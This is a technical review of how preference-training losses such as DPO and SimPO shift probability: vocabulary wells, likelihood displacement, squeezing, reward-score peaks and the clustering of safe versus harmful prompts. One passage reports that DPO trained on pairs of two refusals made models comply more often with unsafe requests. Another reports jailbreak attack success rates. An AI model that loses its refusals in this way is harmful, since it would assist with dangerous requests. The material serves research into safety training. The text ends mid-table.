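The output layer gives each token v in the vocabulary a vector w_v, and the token's score is the inner product of w_v and the hidden state. Adding an offset b raises that score by w_v · b. The log-probability of the token y that actually comes next in a response then changes by

w_y · b − ln Σ p_v exp(w_v · b),

where p_v is the original probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose b raises the score of only one rare token, which starts with a probability of e⁻¹⁷ at every position. If its score rises by 10 nats, every other token loses less than 0.001 nats. A rise of 20 costs every other token 3 nats, and a rise of 30 costs 13. Good and bad responses lose equally, unless they contain the rare token.

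Li and colleagues call a token a vocabulary well when it absorbs most of the probability that other tokens lose. In their main run, Llama-2-7B ranked the best of four driving responses first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But 89% of the lost probability went to the token "textt", and nearly every sampled answer repeated that token.

The same kind of collapse occurred within six times the basic training budget in 14 of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Twelve collapsed onto a single token. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, most samples cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini did not meet the criterion for collapse, but their training ran for only three times the basic budget.

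This didn't happen to Llama-3.2-3B either, even at six times the budget. The log-probability of its chosen responses rose by 1.17 nats per token while that of its rejected responses fell by more than 30, so even this loss function doesn't always make both less likely. In Gemma-2-9B, the log-probability of chosen responses also rose, by 0.62 nats per token, even though the model's samples collapsed.

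Four interventions support the claim that the offset causes the wells:

- Adding only the offset to the original hidden states made the well the most likely token at nearly every position of the rejected responses. Adding only the residual rarely did.
- Hiding the offset from the rejected side of the loss during training prevented a well in the main Llama-2 run, although most of the offset's length remained.
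- Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the base model made the well token dominate its output on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length did not. When the researchers removed the part of the offset that pointed at the well token, the model collapsed onto another token.
- Subtracting half of the offset from the collapsed Llama-2 model as it wrote reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

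The last intervention also complicates the idea of a purely global shift. In the collapsed model, chosen responses averaged −13.4 nats per token and rejected ones −65.0, a gap of 51.6. Subtracting the whole offset raised these averages to −5.3 and −25.0 and reduced the gap to 19.6. The same kind of offset had barely changed the gap when added to the original model, so its effect depends on what else training has changed. On its own, the offset lowers held-out chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but full training lowered them by only 21. The residual evidently prevents much of the drop for chosen responses, and less of it for rejected ones.

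The model can rank responses without that extra gap. Li and colleagues added penalties that limited the offset's length or its effect on token scores. In Llama-2 runs at three times the basic budget, the training gap reached 30 to 37 nats per token with these controls and 67 to 87 without them. Nearly all of the difference came from lower scores for rejected responses in the runs without controls. Across eight base models, held-out ranking accuracy was at most 1.8 percentage points lower with the controls than in comparable runs without them, except in one Gemma-2-9B run, where it was 3.1 points lower.

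### Does the same shift explain DPO?

DPO also produces a common-mode offset, but a much weaker one. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same UltraFeedback pairs with different losses, including SimPO, which also scores responses by average log-probability per token but usually stops pushing good and bad responses apart at a much smaller gap. In the table, the dose is the score advantage that the offset gives a candidate well token, divided by the lead that the original model's most likely token had over that candidate. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

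| Loss and training budget | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples | Held-out ranking accuracy | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 0.68 | 25% |
| SimPO | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 0.67 | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, triple budget | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 0.76 | 7% |
| DPO | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.63 | 68% |
| DPO, triple budget | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.64 | 66% |

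The offset can make the well token the most likely token only if the dose exceeds one. Across 510 training snapshots, no well token was the most likely at more than half of the rejected positions while the median dose was below one. Under DPO, the dose stayed far below one even with three times the training.

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how wide a gap each loss continues to reward. With their settings, the per-token loss almost stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches 42 nats per token. DPO does so at about 0.3 nats per token, because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, which averages 182 tokens in these data.

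Ranking accuracy did not reveal the damage. The original Llama-2 model already scored 0.60, so DPO raised accuracy only slightly, even though its answers were much better. Across 17 runs with different losses and settings, those with better held-out ranking won less often under the reward model (rank correlation −0.78). The runs that ranked best also used the losses that moved the model furthest, so this correlation doesn't show that ranking well harms a model. Wells were not the only cause of bad text. Ordinary SimPO produced strings of unrelated words without forming a well, and adding its offset to the original model did not reproduce those strings.

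These results support the claim that DPO produces a shared hidden shift, but not the claim that this shift causes the joint fall in likelihood. On its own, the shift lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 0.005 nats per token and of rejected ones by 0.013, about as much as a random shift of the same length would. Over 182 tokens, that comes to only 0.9 and 2.4 nats. Gradient entanglement and spillover are better-supported explanations for DPO, because researchers have observed both in DPO updates.

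Training without preferences can also produce a shared offset. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only to imitate the chosen driving responses, without a ranking term, the model developed an offset with a length of 56 and a cosine of 0.99 between the chosen and rejected sides. The offset raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats, and no well appeared.

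## Where does the lost probability go?

If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In some experiments the lost probability moved to near-copies of the chosen response, and in others to answers with the opposite meaning. There is also evidence that it moves to tokens that were already the most likely.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

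Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. To see which responses gain, they used single-token answers to prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives the chosen token's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

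| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "No" | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
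| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B was benign because the tokens that gained probability were other forms of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space in front. In OLMo-1B, however, training to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" much more likely, even though it means the opposite of both.

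Because there was only one prompt and each answer was a single token, neither spillover between pairs nor repeated words can explain these falls. The chosen token also lost probability in models that had not gone through the fine-tuning stage, and under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

### How "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

When the responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction

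w_chosen − w_rejected,

where each w is the output vector from which the model computes a token's score. This changes the score of any token v in proportion to w_v · (w_chosen − w_rejected), so the tokens whose vectors point most nearly in that direction gain the most.

Suppose output vectors had only one coordinate, for how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. If "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, the direction of the step is −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards "Yes". A step of 0.5 raises the score of "Yes" by 1, and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 1.5. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", they end at 0.52, 0.46 and 0.02. The preference loss has improved, because "No" is now 28 times as likely as "Never", up from 17, but the probability that both words lost has gone to "Yes".

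A real step also changes the output vectors, which helps raise the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is fixed, training the output vectors on one pair never makes a single-token chosen response less likely. The fall in probability therefore depends on the hidden state changing.

For longer responses, they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

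CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

H_w is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, g_w · g_l − ‖g_w‖² > 0, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in that probability. The exact theory multiplies each inner product between two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The CHES score sets every coefficient to one because most are positive in practice.

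To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The probability of chosen responses fell steeply in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

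Length could account for some of this success. Nearly all hidden states in these models have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of m tokens and a rejected one of n tokens have a CHES score of m(n − m). A 100-token chosen response paired with a 150-token rejected one then scores +5,000, and the reverse pair scores −7,500, although the hidden states are identical. The researchers found that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer, and they divided by length to avoid this bias when they used the score to filter data.

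### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Catastrophic displacement can also occur with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

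The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the requests had two refusals, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lowering the probability of one refusal lowered that of the other, and the models complied more often. Labelling the two refusals at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choice between them was not the cause.

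The data were on-policy, and even ideal training on such data lowers the average log-probability of chosen and rejected responses taken together. But ideal training would not have moved the lost probability to harmful answers.

Filtering the preference pairs prevented the damage, and DPO raised the refusal rate when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate again. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer often had low scores, so the filter tended to keep the pairs that showed the distinction training was meant to teach.

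Training on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs where neither response was a refusal. Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal. They take DPO's success at general instruction-following as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different route for the lost probability, called the squeezing effect, which depends on how likely the rejected response already is. The effect comes from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities.

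Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one, the rejected token. The gradient of the rejected token's log-probability with respect to the score of token i is 1 − pᵢ if i is the rejected token and −pᵢ otherwise. A unit step against this gradient therefore lowers the rejected token's score by 0.99 and raises every other token's score by its current probability. Exponentiating the new scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the new probabilities.

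| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The most likely token gains probability and every other token loses it, including two that the training step did not target. Only about 8% of the gain comes from the rejected token, which had almost no probability to begin with.

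For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains only if its probability exceeds

Σ pⱼ² − p_rejected,

where the sum runs over all tokens. In the example this threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, and only the most likely token is above it. A more probable rejected token lowers the threshold, so more of the other tokens can gain. The next table applies the same unit step to different rejected tokens.

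| Rejected token | Token at 0.70 | Token at 0.20 | Token at 0.09 | Token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one at 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| the one at 0.20 | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| the one at 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

When the rejected token starts at a probability of 0.70, all the other tokens gain probability. When it starts at 0.20, most of the most likely token's gain comes from the rejected token, and only 18% comes from the other two. Ren and Sutherland describe a general trend in which an unlikely rejected response makes the most likely response gain more and the remaining responses lose more. In this example the remaining tokens do lose more, but the most likely token gains only 0.10 when the rejected token is rare, compared with 0.18 when the rejected token starts at 0.20.

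DPO weights each pair only by how much the model has changed relative to the reference model, so it does not push less on responses that were already unlikely before training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy, because DPO often fails to suppress their gradient. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent, meaning steps that increase the loss on unwanted responses.

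The example leaves out the push on the chosen response, which can cancel the squeezing. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position after the same words, the terms in pᵢ cancel, and only the scores of those two tokens change. If the second token is the chosen one, a unit step gives probabilities of 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003, so the most likely token loses probability. Squeezing therefore matters mainly after the two responses diverge, where the push on a rejected token has no matching push on a chosen token in the same context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training.

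### Measurements on rephrased and scrambled responses

To find out which responses gain probability in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the pair, including rephrased versions of both paired responses, chosen responses to other prompts, random English sentences and scrambled words.

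None of the tracked response types gained probability during DPO. The chosen responses lost it most slowly, followed by rephrased versions of them, then rephrased versions of the rejected responses, and the rejected responses lost it fastest. The model had never trained on the rephrased versions, so this order is evidence that the preference carried over to similar text, but only as a difference in how fast the responses lost probability.

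The most likely tokens at each step gained probability. At every position in each chosen response, the researchers took the most likely next token given the words before it. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90 nats. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, Pythia-410M's most likely output also gained probability.

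This measurement shows that the next-token distributions became more peaked, but not which complete responses gained probability. The preceding words always came from the chosen response, so the most likely tokens don't form a text the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper peaks could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

They also tested whether the effect depends on rejected responses being unlikely. Before DPO, they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which made the rejected ones much more likely. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly and those of the most likely tokens rose more slowly, as the theory predicts. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 47% of the time before DPO, 65% after two epochs and 69% after four. Claude preferred them 47%, 52% and 60% of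 the time. The extra SFT changed more than the probability of the rejected responses, so the better answers may not come entirely from weaker squeezing.

### Does the probability move outside the data?

In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues argue that when both responses in a pair become less likely, probability shifts to responses outside the dataset. They trained a small network on four prompts, each with four possible responses, two of which were not in the preference data. DPO failed to suppress some of the responses outside the data, particularly on two of the prompts. Toy experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues showed the same kind of shift.

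For a real model, the evidence is indirect. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked

log [p(chosen) + p(rejected)].

This quantity fell, and they concluded that responses outside the data had gained probability. That follows because probabilities sum to 1, but the gain can be extremely small. If training completely removed a response with a log-probability of −100 nats, all other responses together would gain less than 10⁻⁴³ in probability.

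For long answers, almost all the probability is therefore outside the dataset both before and after training. The effect of training depends on how it moves probability among those responses, which can't be determined from the total for the dataset pair. Every type of response outside the data that Ren and Sutherland tracked fell, so these responses don't all rise together. One-token answers are different because the chosen token in Razin and colleagues' experiments often began with more than 95% of the probability and lost a large amount in absolute terms.

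### Can preference data spread the probability out?

Squeezing concentrates probability on a few outputs. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, propose that preference data can either concentrate the distribution or smooth it, and that smoothing explains likelihood displacement. They describe an update by how much it multiplies each response's probability:

q(y) = [p(y) / p_ref(y)] / Σ [p(y′) / p_ref(y′)],

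where the sum runs over all responses. They call q the differential information distribution. Its entropy, the average of −log q, is low when a few responses account for most of q and high when q is spread widely.

They claim that an update concentrates probability on the reference model's peaks when q has lower entropy than the reference model, and smooths them when q has higher entropy. General instruction-following rewards many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety, so they expect q to have high entropy. If the chosen responses are near the reference model's peaks, smoothing makes those responses less likely even as the model improves.

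With Mistral-7B, they estimated that the preferences in UltraFeedback had an entropy of 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro, another instruction-following dataset, the estimates were 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses on both datasets, as they had predicted.

However, this comparison can't establish that the model became smoother. Suppose training raises every reference probability to the power k and rescales, which sharpens the distribution whenever k is above 1. Then q is proportional to p_ref to the power k − 1, and its entropy is lower than the reference model's only if k is above 2. Sharpening with k between 1 and 2 would therefore count as smoothing. In the squeezing example, too, the distribution becomes more concentrated, with the entropy of the four probabilities falling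 from 0.83 to 0.63 nats, but q has an entropy of 1.25 nats. Won and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative argument, not a proof.

Their estimates also disagree with each other. In theory, the q of a fully trained DPO model should match the q they estimated from the preferences. But excluding one value they flagged as a possible outlier, they measured 334 to 426 nats in DPO models trained on Magpie-Pro, about half the earlier figures. Two of the three remaining values are below the 418 nats reported for the reference model, which would mean concentration by their criterion. Incomplete training or noisy estimates could explain the gap.

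They also compared DPO with a variant that raises the probability of chosen responses while lowering that of rejected ones or holding it steady. With the variant, q had lower entropy than in nearly all the DPO runs. The variant generally did worse than DPO on open-ended instructions but better on factual and reasoning questions. These results fit the idea that different tasks need different kinds of update, though they don't show that the DPO models had become smoother.

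### Do these accounts conflict?

Smoothing lowers the probability of the most likely output, while squeezing raises it. If training smoothed the four-token example by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, the probabilities would become 0.50, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.06. The most likely token would lose probability and the other three would gain it. In Ren and Sutherland's runs the most likely tokens gained probability, so smoothing is a poor explanation for what happened in those models.

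The accounts also start from different assumptions about the data. Ren and Sutherland consider pairs written by other models or people, so the model being trained probably assigns both responses a low probability. Won and colleagues assume that chosen responses are near the reference model's peaks, as they might be after SFT on those responses. Smoothing lowers the likelihood of a chosen response at a peak, and squeezing can lower the likelihood of one away from the peaks, so a drop in chosen likelihood is compatible with either. Comparing the entropy of the model's own outputs before and after training would more directly test which one occurred.

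Squeezing doesn't explain Razin and colleagues' results either. In OLMo-1B, "No" was the most likely token, at 0.85, but it fell to 0.01 while "Yes" became more likely. Ren and Sutherland prove squeezing for logistic regression, where the inputs to the output layer are fixed. Training a language model also changes the hidden state, which can raise the probability of a token that was not the most likely one. Vocabulary wells, which can form around rare tokens, also depend on changes in the hidden state. In the refusal experiment, the models had written the rejected responses themselves, so the probability of those responses was not unusually low, and the similarity of the two responses better explains the result.

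Squeezing and hidden-state movement therefore seem to be separate mechanisms that can operate in the same model. The evidence for smoothing is weaker because nobody in these studies observed it directly in a model's outputs.

### The responses missing from the plots

A plot of chosen and rejected likelihoods leaves out all other responses, even though they may gain most of the probability. The two curves could be well separated while the model mostly writes something else. In the refusal experiment, the chosen refusals lost probability while the loss improved, as in many ordinary DPO runs, but the model became less safe. In the "Yes" over "No" experiment, the chosen token lost almost all its probability, but the answer stayed the same.

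Such a plot also can't show whether the responses that gained probability were good or bad. Razin and colleagues could tell in the refusal experiment because they had a judge model classify the trained models' responses.

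## Do good and bad separate anywhere other than in the likelihoods?

Researchers have found two groups outside the likelihoods. Scores from some reward models have two peaks, and a pair of models trained on right and wrong answers separates the two much better than one model's likelihoods do. The hidden states of aligned models also form separate clusters, but these are clusters of prompts, not responses. None of these results comes from the likelihoods of a single preference-trained model.

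### Two peaks in reward-model scores

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, used a reward model to score answers to nine random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training, wrote 1,024 answers to each problem. Faria and Smith fitted a mixture of two normal curves to the scores for each problem, and they report that the scores consistently had two peaks with all three reward models they used.

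Each histogram covers one prompt, so differences between prompts can't have produced the peaks. The fit is weaker evidence, because one skewed group can look like two, and the paper reports no test against a single peak.

Faria and Smith suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss causes the two peaks by pushing preferred and non-preferred responses into separate clusters. This could happen on the training pairs, where a reward model can memorise which response won, but it is a less convincing explanation for new responses. The loss only compares responses in pairs, so a middling response wins against a poor one and loses against a good one. If quality is normally distributed and the reward model has learned it correctly, pushing the scores further apart only widens their distribution, which still has one peak.

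A simpler explanation is that answers to maths problems are right or wrong, and the reward model partly distinguishes the two. Colouring the histograms by correctness would test this, but Faria and Smith don't split the scores that way. One of their reward models could not settle the question in any case, because its loss and its training pairs, which were chosen according to the true answers, both favour two groups.

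Another test is to use the same loss on tasks without right answers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They used general-instruction prompts from UltraFeedback and treated the scores of responses to each prompt as normally distributed. As an illustration, they plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two random prompts under two reward models, one of which, Skywork, uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The normal curves they fitted to the Skywork scores had means of 11.6 and 4.3 and standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.4.

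If the loss alone produced two clusters, a single normal curve should fit Skywork's scores badly. But Xiao and colleagues assumed normality without testing it, and they acknowledge that reward scores are often skewed or clustered. Two prompts per reward model is also a very small sample. The task is still the more likely cause of the peaks, though none of these studies has separated the task's effect from the loss's.

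Xiao and colleagues also tested whether pairs with widely separated scores make better training data for DPO. They sampled 200 responses per prompt and built pairs from seven points in the score distribution, including the lowest score, the highest, and points one and two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's.

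| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| highest score | lowest score | 43.1% |
| highest score | two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1% |
| highest score | the mean | 47.7% |
| highest score | two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9% |

The model learned little from pairs of responses with similar scores, but the pairs with the widest gap in scores did not give the best results either. Among the pairs that included the highest-scoring response, training loss was lowest when the other response was the lowest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weaker results from these pairs to overfitting on outliers. A model can therefore separate its training pairs more completely and still write worse answers.

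### What ideal training would do to the peaks

Faria and Smith also work out how the two peaks would change under the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses form two normal groups. In the ideal model, each group keeps its standard deviation σ, its mean μ moves up to

μ + σ²/β,

and its share of the responses is multiplied by

exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

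before rescaling. Both the mean and the spread of a group therefore affect whether it survives. The table applies the formulas to right answers with a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers with a mean of 0. Each group starts with half of the responses.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | β | New mean, wrong | New mean, right | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
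| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 0.03% |

In the first row, training removes the lower of the two peaks in the scores of the model's own responses. In the last row, wrong answers predominate because their scores are more widely spread and a few are extremely high. This result assumes that the scores follow a normal curve far into its tail. A wrong answer scoring 16 is eight standard deviations above the original mean, so no realistic sample would contain one. But it illustrates a real risk that strong optimisation can select bad responses which the reward model overrates. In Faria and Smith's experiments, choosing the highest-scoring sample reduced errors at first, then increased them as the number of samples grew.

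In an ideally trained model, implicit rewards have the same shape as the true rewards. If a reward model's scores have two peaks, ideal training on those scores would therefore produce implicit rewards with two peaks, but the scores don't show that DPO achieves this. The responses in the GSM8K histograms came from a model before preference training, so the histograms don't show how its likelihoods would change.

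### Pushing scores to the ends of a scale

A reward model can also have two groups because its training asks for them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one:

Σ p_chosen(k) × P(rejected rating is below k),

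where the sum runs over the nine ratings. Moving a little of the chosen response's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises this sum in proportion to the probability that the rejected response is rated exactly k. The change can never lower the sum, so training pushes chosen responses towards 9 and, by the same reasoning, rejected ones towards 1.

A further training stage adds labels of good, normal and bad, and trains the model to rate good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses as a test. Without the extra stage, the 32-billion-parameter model mostly scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With the stage, scores for the good responses moved into the top third of the scale and scores for the bad ones into the bottom third.

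How the responses were chosen explains much of this split. Suppose that quality follows one normal curve and experts pick responses from the best and worst tenths. The two samples then have means about 3.5 standard deviations apart on the original scale, while each sample has a standard deviation of only 0.41 on that scale. The gap is about 8.5 times the standard deviation within each sample. Even perfectly accurate scores would therefore fall into two widely separated groups, because the test has no middling responses to fill the gap.

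The wider split also didn't make the model better at ranking overall. Its average score on four reward-model benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9. Its score rose from 66.1 to 67.3 on one that tests correctness, but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The split did improve calibration, which measures whether stated probabilities match how often the model is right. When the researchers grouped RewardBench ratings into the three quality levels, the calibration error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

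When annotators disagree about a single response, this kind of reward model may also concentrate its probability on both a low rating and a high one. These two peaks reflect the disagreement, not two kinds of response.

### Clusters of safe and harmful prompts

Separation can also occur inside a language model. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, measured the distance between a model's hidden states for safe prompts and for harmful ones. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions p and q overlap:

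distance = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx.

The product of the two densities contributes a lot to the integral where both are high. The integral falls from 1 for identical distributions to zero for distributions that don't overlap at all, so the distance rises from zero to infinity. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the formula reduces to d²/8, where d is the gap between the means in standard deviations. A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to d = 2, and a distance of 2 to d = 4. Two equal groups in one dimension show two peaks only when d is greater than 2. Unequal spreads also increase the distance, even when the means are the same.

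Haldar and colleagues trained five open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DPO and three other methods, including BCO, which classifies each response as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw out an undesired response.

| Model | Distance before | Distance after DPO | Attack success after DPO | Distance after BCO | Attack success after BCO |
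|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 2.10 | 2.91 | 6.2% | 6.50 | 4.7% |
| Llama2-7B (after SFT) | 2.01 | 3.67 | 21.2% | 3.43 | 0.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.14 | 1.20 | 5.0% | 2.91 | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 87.7% | 8.94 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 4.6% | 11.77 | 0.6% |

The distance between the clusters of safe and harmful prompts grew in every case except Mistral-7B with DPO. That exception is doubtful because Mistral's figures before training are identical to Llama3.2-1B's on both of the paper's cluster measures, which may be a copying error. The clusters were also far apart before training, by about 3 to 4 standard deviations if they were bell-shaped with equal spread. On that reading, the models already separated safe from harmful prompts, and training mostly widened the separation.

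DPO produced the smallest distance in four of the five models. Haldar and colleagues explain this with a simulation of two normal distributions, in which the DPO objective levelled off sooner than the other objectives as the distributions moved apart. DPO therefore rewards further separation less once the groups are already distinct.

The link between distance and resistance to attack is moderate. Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 (p = 0.027), and their plot uses the logarithm of the attack success rate. Across the 20 trained models in their results, the correlation is about −0.30 with the raw rates and about −0.54 with logarithms, leaving out the one model whose rate was zero. Without Mistral-7B after DPO, the raw correlation weakens to about −0.18. Llama2-7B goes against the pattern, because BCO gave it both the smallest distance and the lowest attack success rate of the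 four methods.

The training data may explain the clusters. In most of the experiments, the chosen response to a safe prompt was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a fixed refusal. For harmful prompts, the refusal was chosen and a harmful answer was rejected. To fit both kinds of pair, a model has to recognise whether a prompt is safe or harmful. With ordinary preference data, where both responses to a safe prompt were helpful, Llama3.2-1B had a distance of 2.53 after DPO instead of 2.91, and an attack success rate of 8.8% instead of 6.2%.

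These are clusters of safe and harmful prompts, not of good and bad responses. A model's hidden states may separate harmful prompts from safe ones even if the model still complies with the harmful ones. After DPO, Mistral-7B had a distance of 2.02, a gap of about 4 standard deviations, yet 88% of attacks on it succeeded. Separating the prompts allows a refusal to be likely after harmful prompts and unlikely after safe ones. It doesn't determine how much more likely a refusal is than a harmful answer to the same prompt, or whether training made either response more likely. A shift common to every hidden state, such as the common-mode offset, would not change the distance.

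### Splitting responses at the average reward

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to responses. Its method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The paper proves that, with unlimited samples and a suitable loss, each round of ideal training leaves probability only on responses that were above average in the previous round. The surviving responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

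Suppose four responses start out equally likely, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the first round keeps only the two responses above it, each with a probability of 50%. The average is now 0.75, so the second round keeps only the response with a reward of 0.9. The probability of the response with a reward of 0.6 goes from 25% to 50% and then to zero, although its quality never changed.

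This theorem predicts the sharpest possible separation in likelihoods. But the dividing line is the current average, so a method of this kind would split responses into two groups even if their quality varied smoothly. The theorem also describes an ideal update, which training with a limited number of samples can only approximate.

### Learning from wrong answers

A model may be able to tell good answers from bad ones even when its likelihoods don't show it. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this with two copies of a model, made by adding two small sets of trainable weights to the same base. They trained one copy on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with wrong answers, in both cases by raising the likelihood of the answers. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice question, they used the score

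log p₊(answer) − log p₋(answer),

where p₊ comes from the copy trained on correct answers and p₋ from the copy trained on wrong ones. They call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio.

Dividing p₊ by p₋ cancels the plausibility that right and wrong answers share. One of the paper's questions is which substance is a compound, with "table salt" as the correct answer and "salt water" as a tempting wrong one. Suppose p₊ is 0.10 for "table salt" and 0.12 for "salt water", while p₋ is 0.02 for "table salt" and 0.15 for "salt water". The first copy alone would choose "salt water", but the ratios are 5 for "table salt" and 0.8 for "salt water", so Likra chooses "table salt". If the two copies matched the true frequencies of right and wrong answers exactly, comparing these ratios would be the best possible way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

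The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Test | Before training | Correct answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
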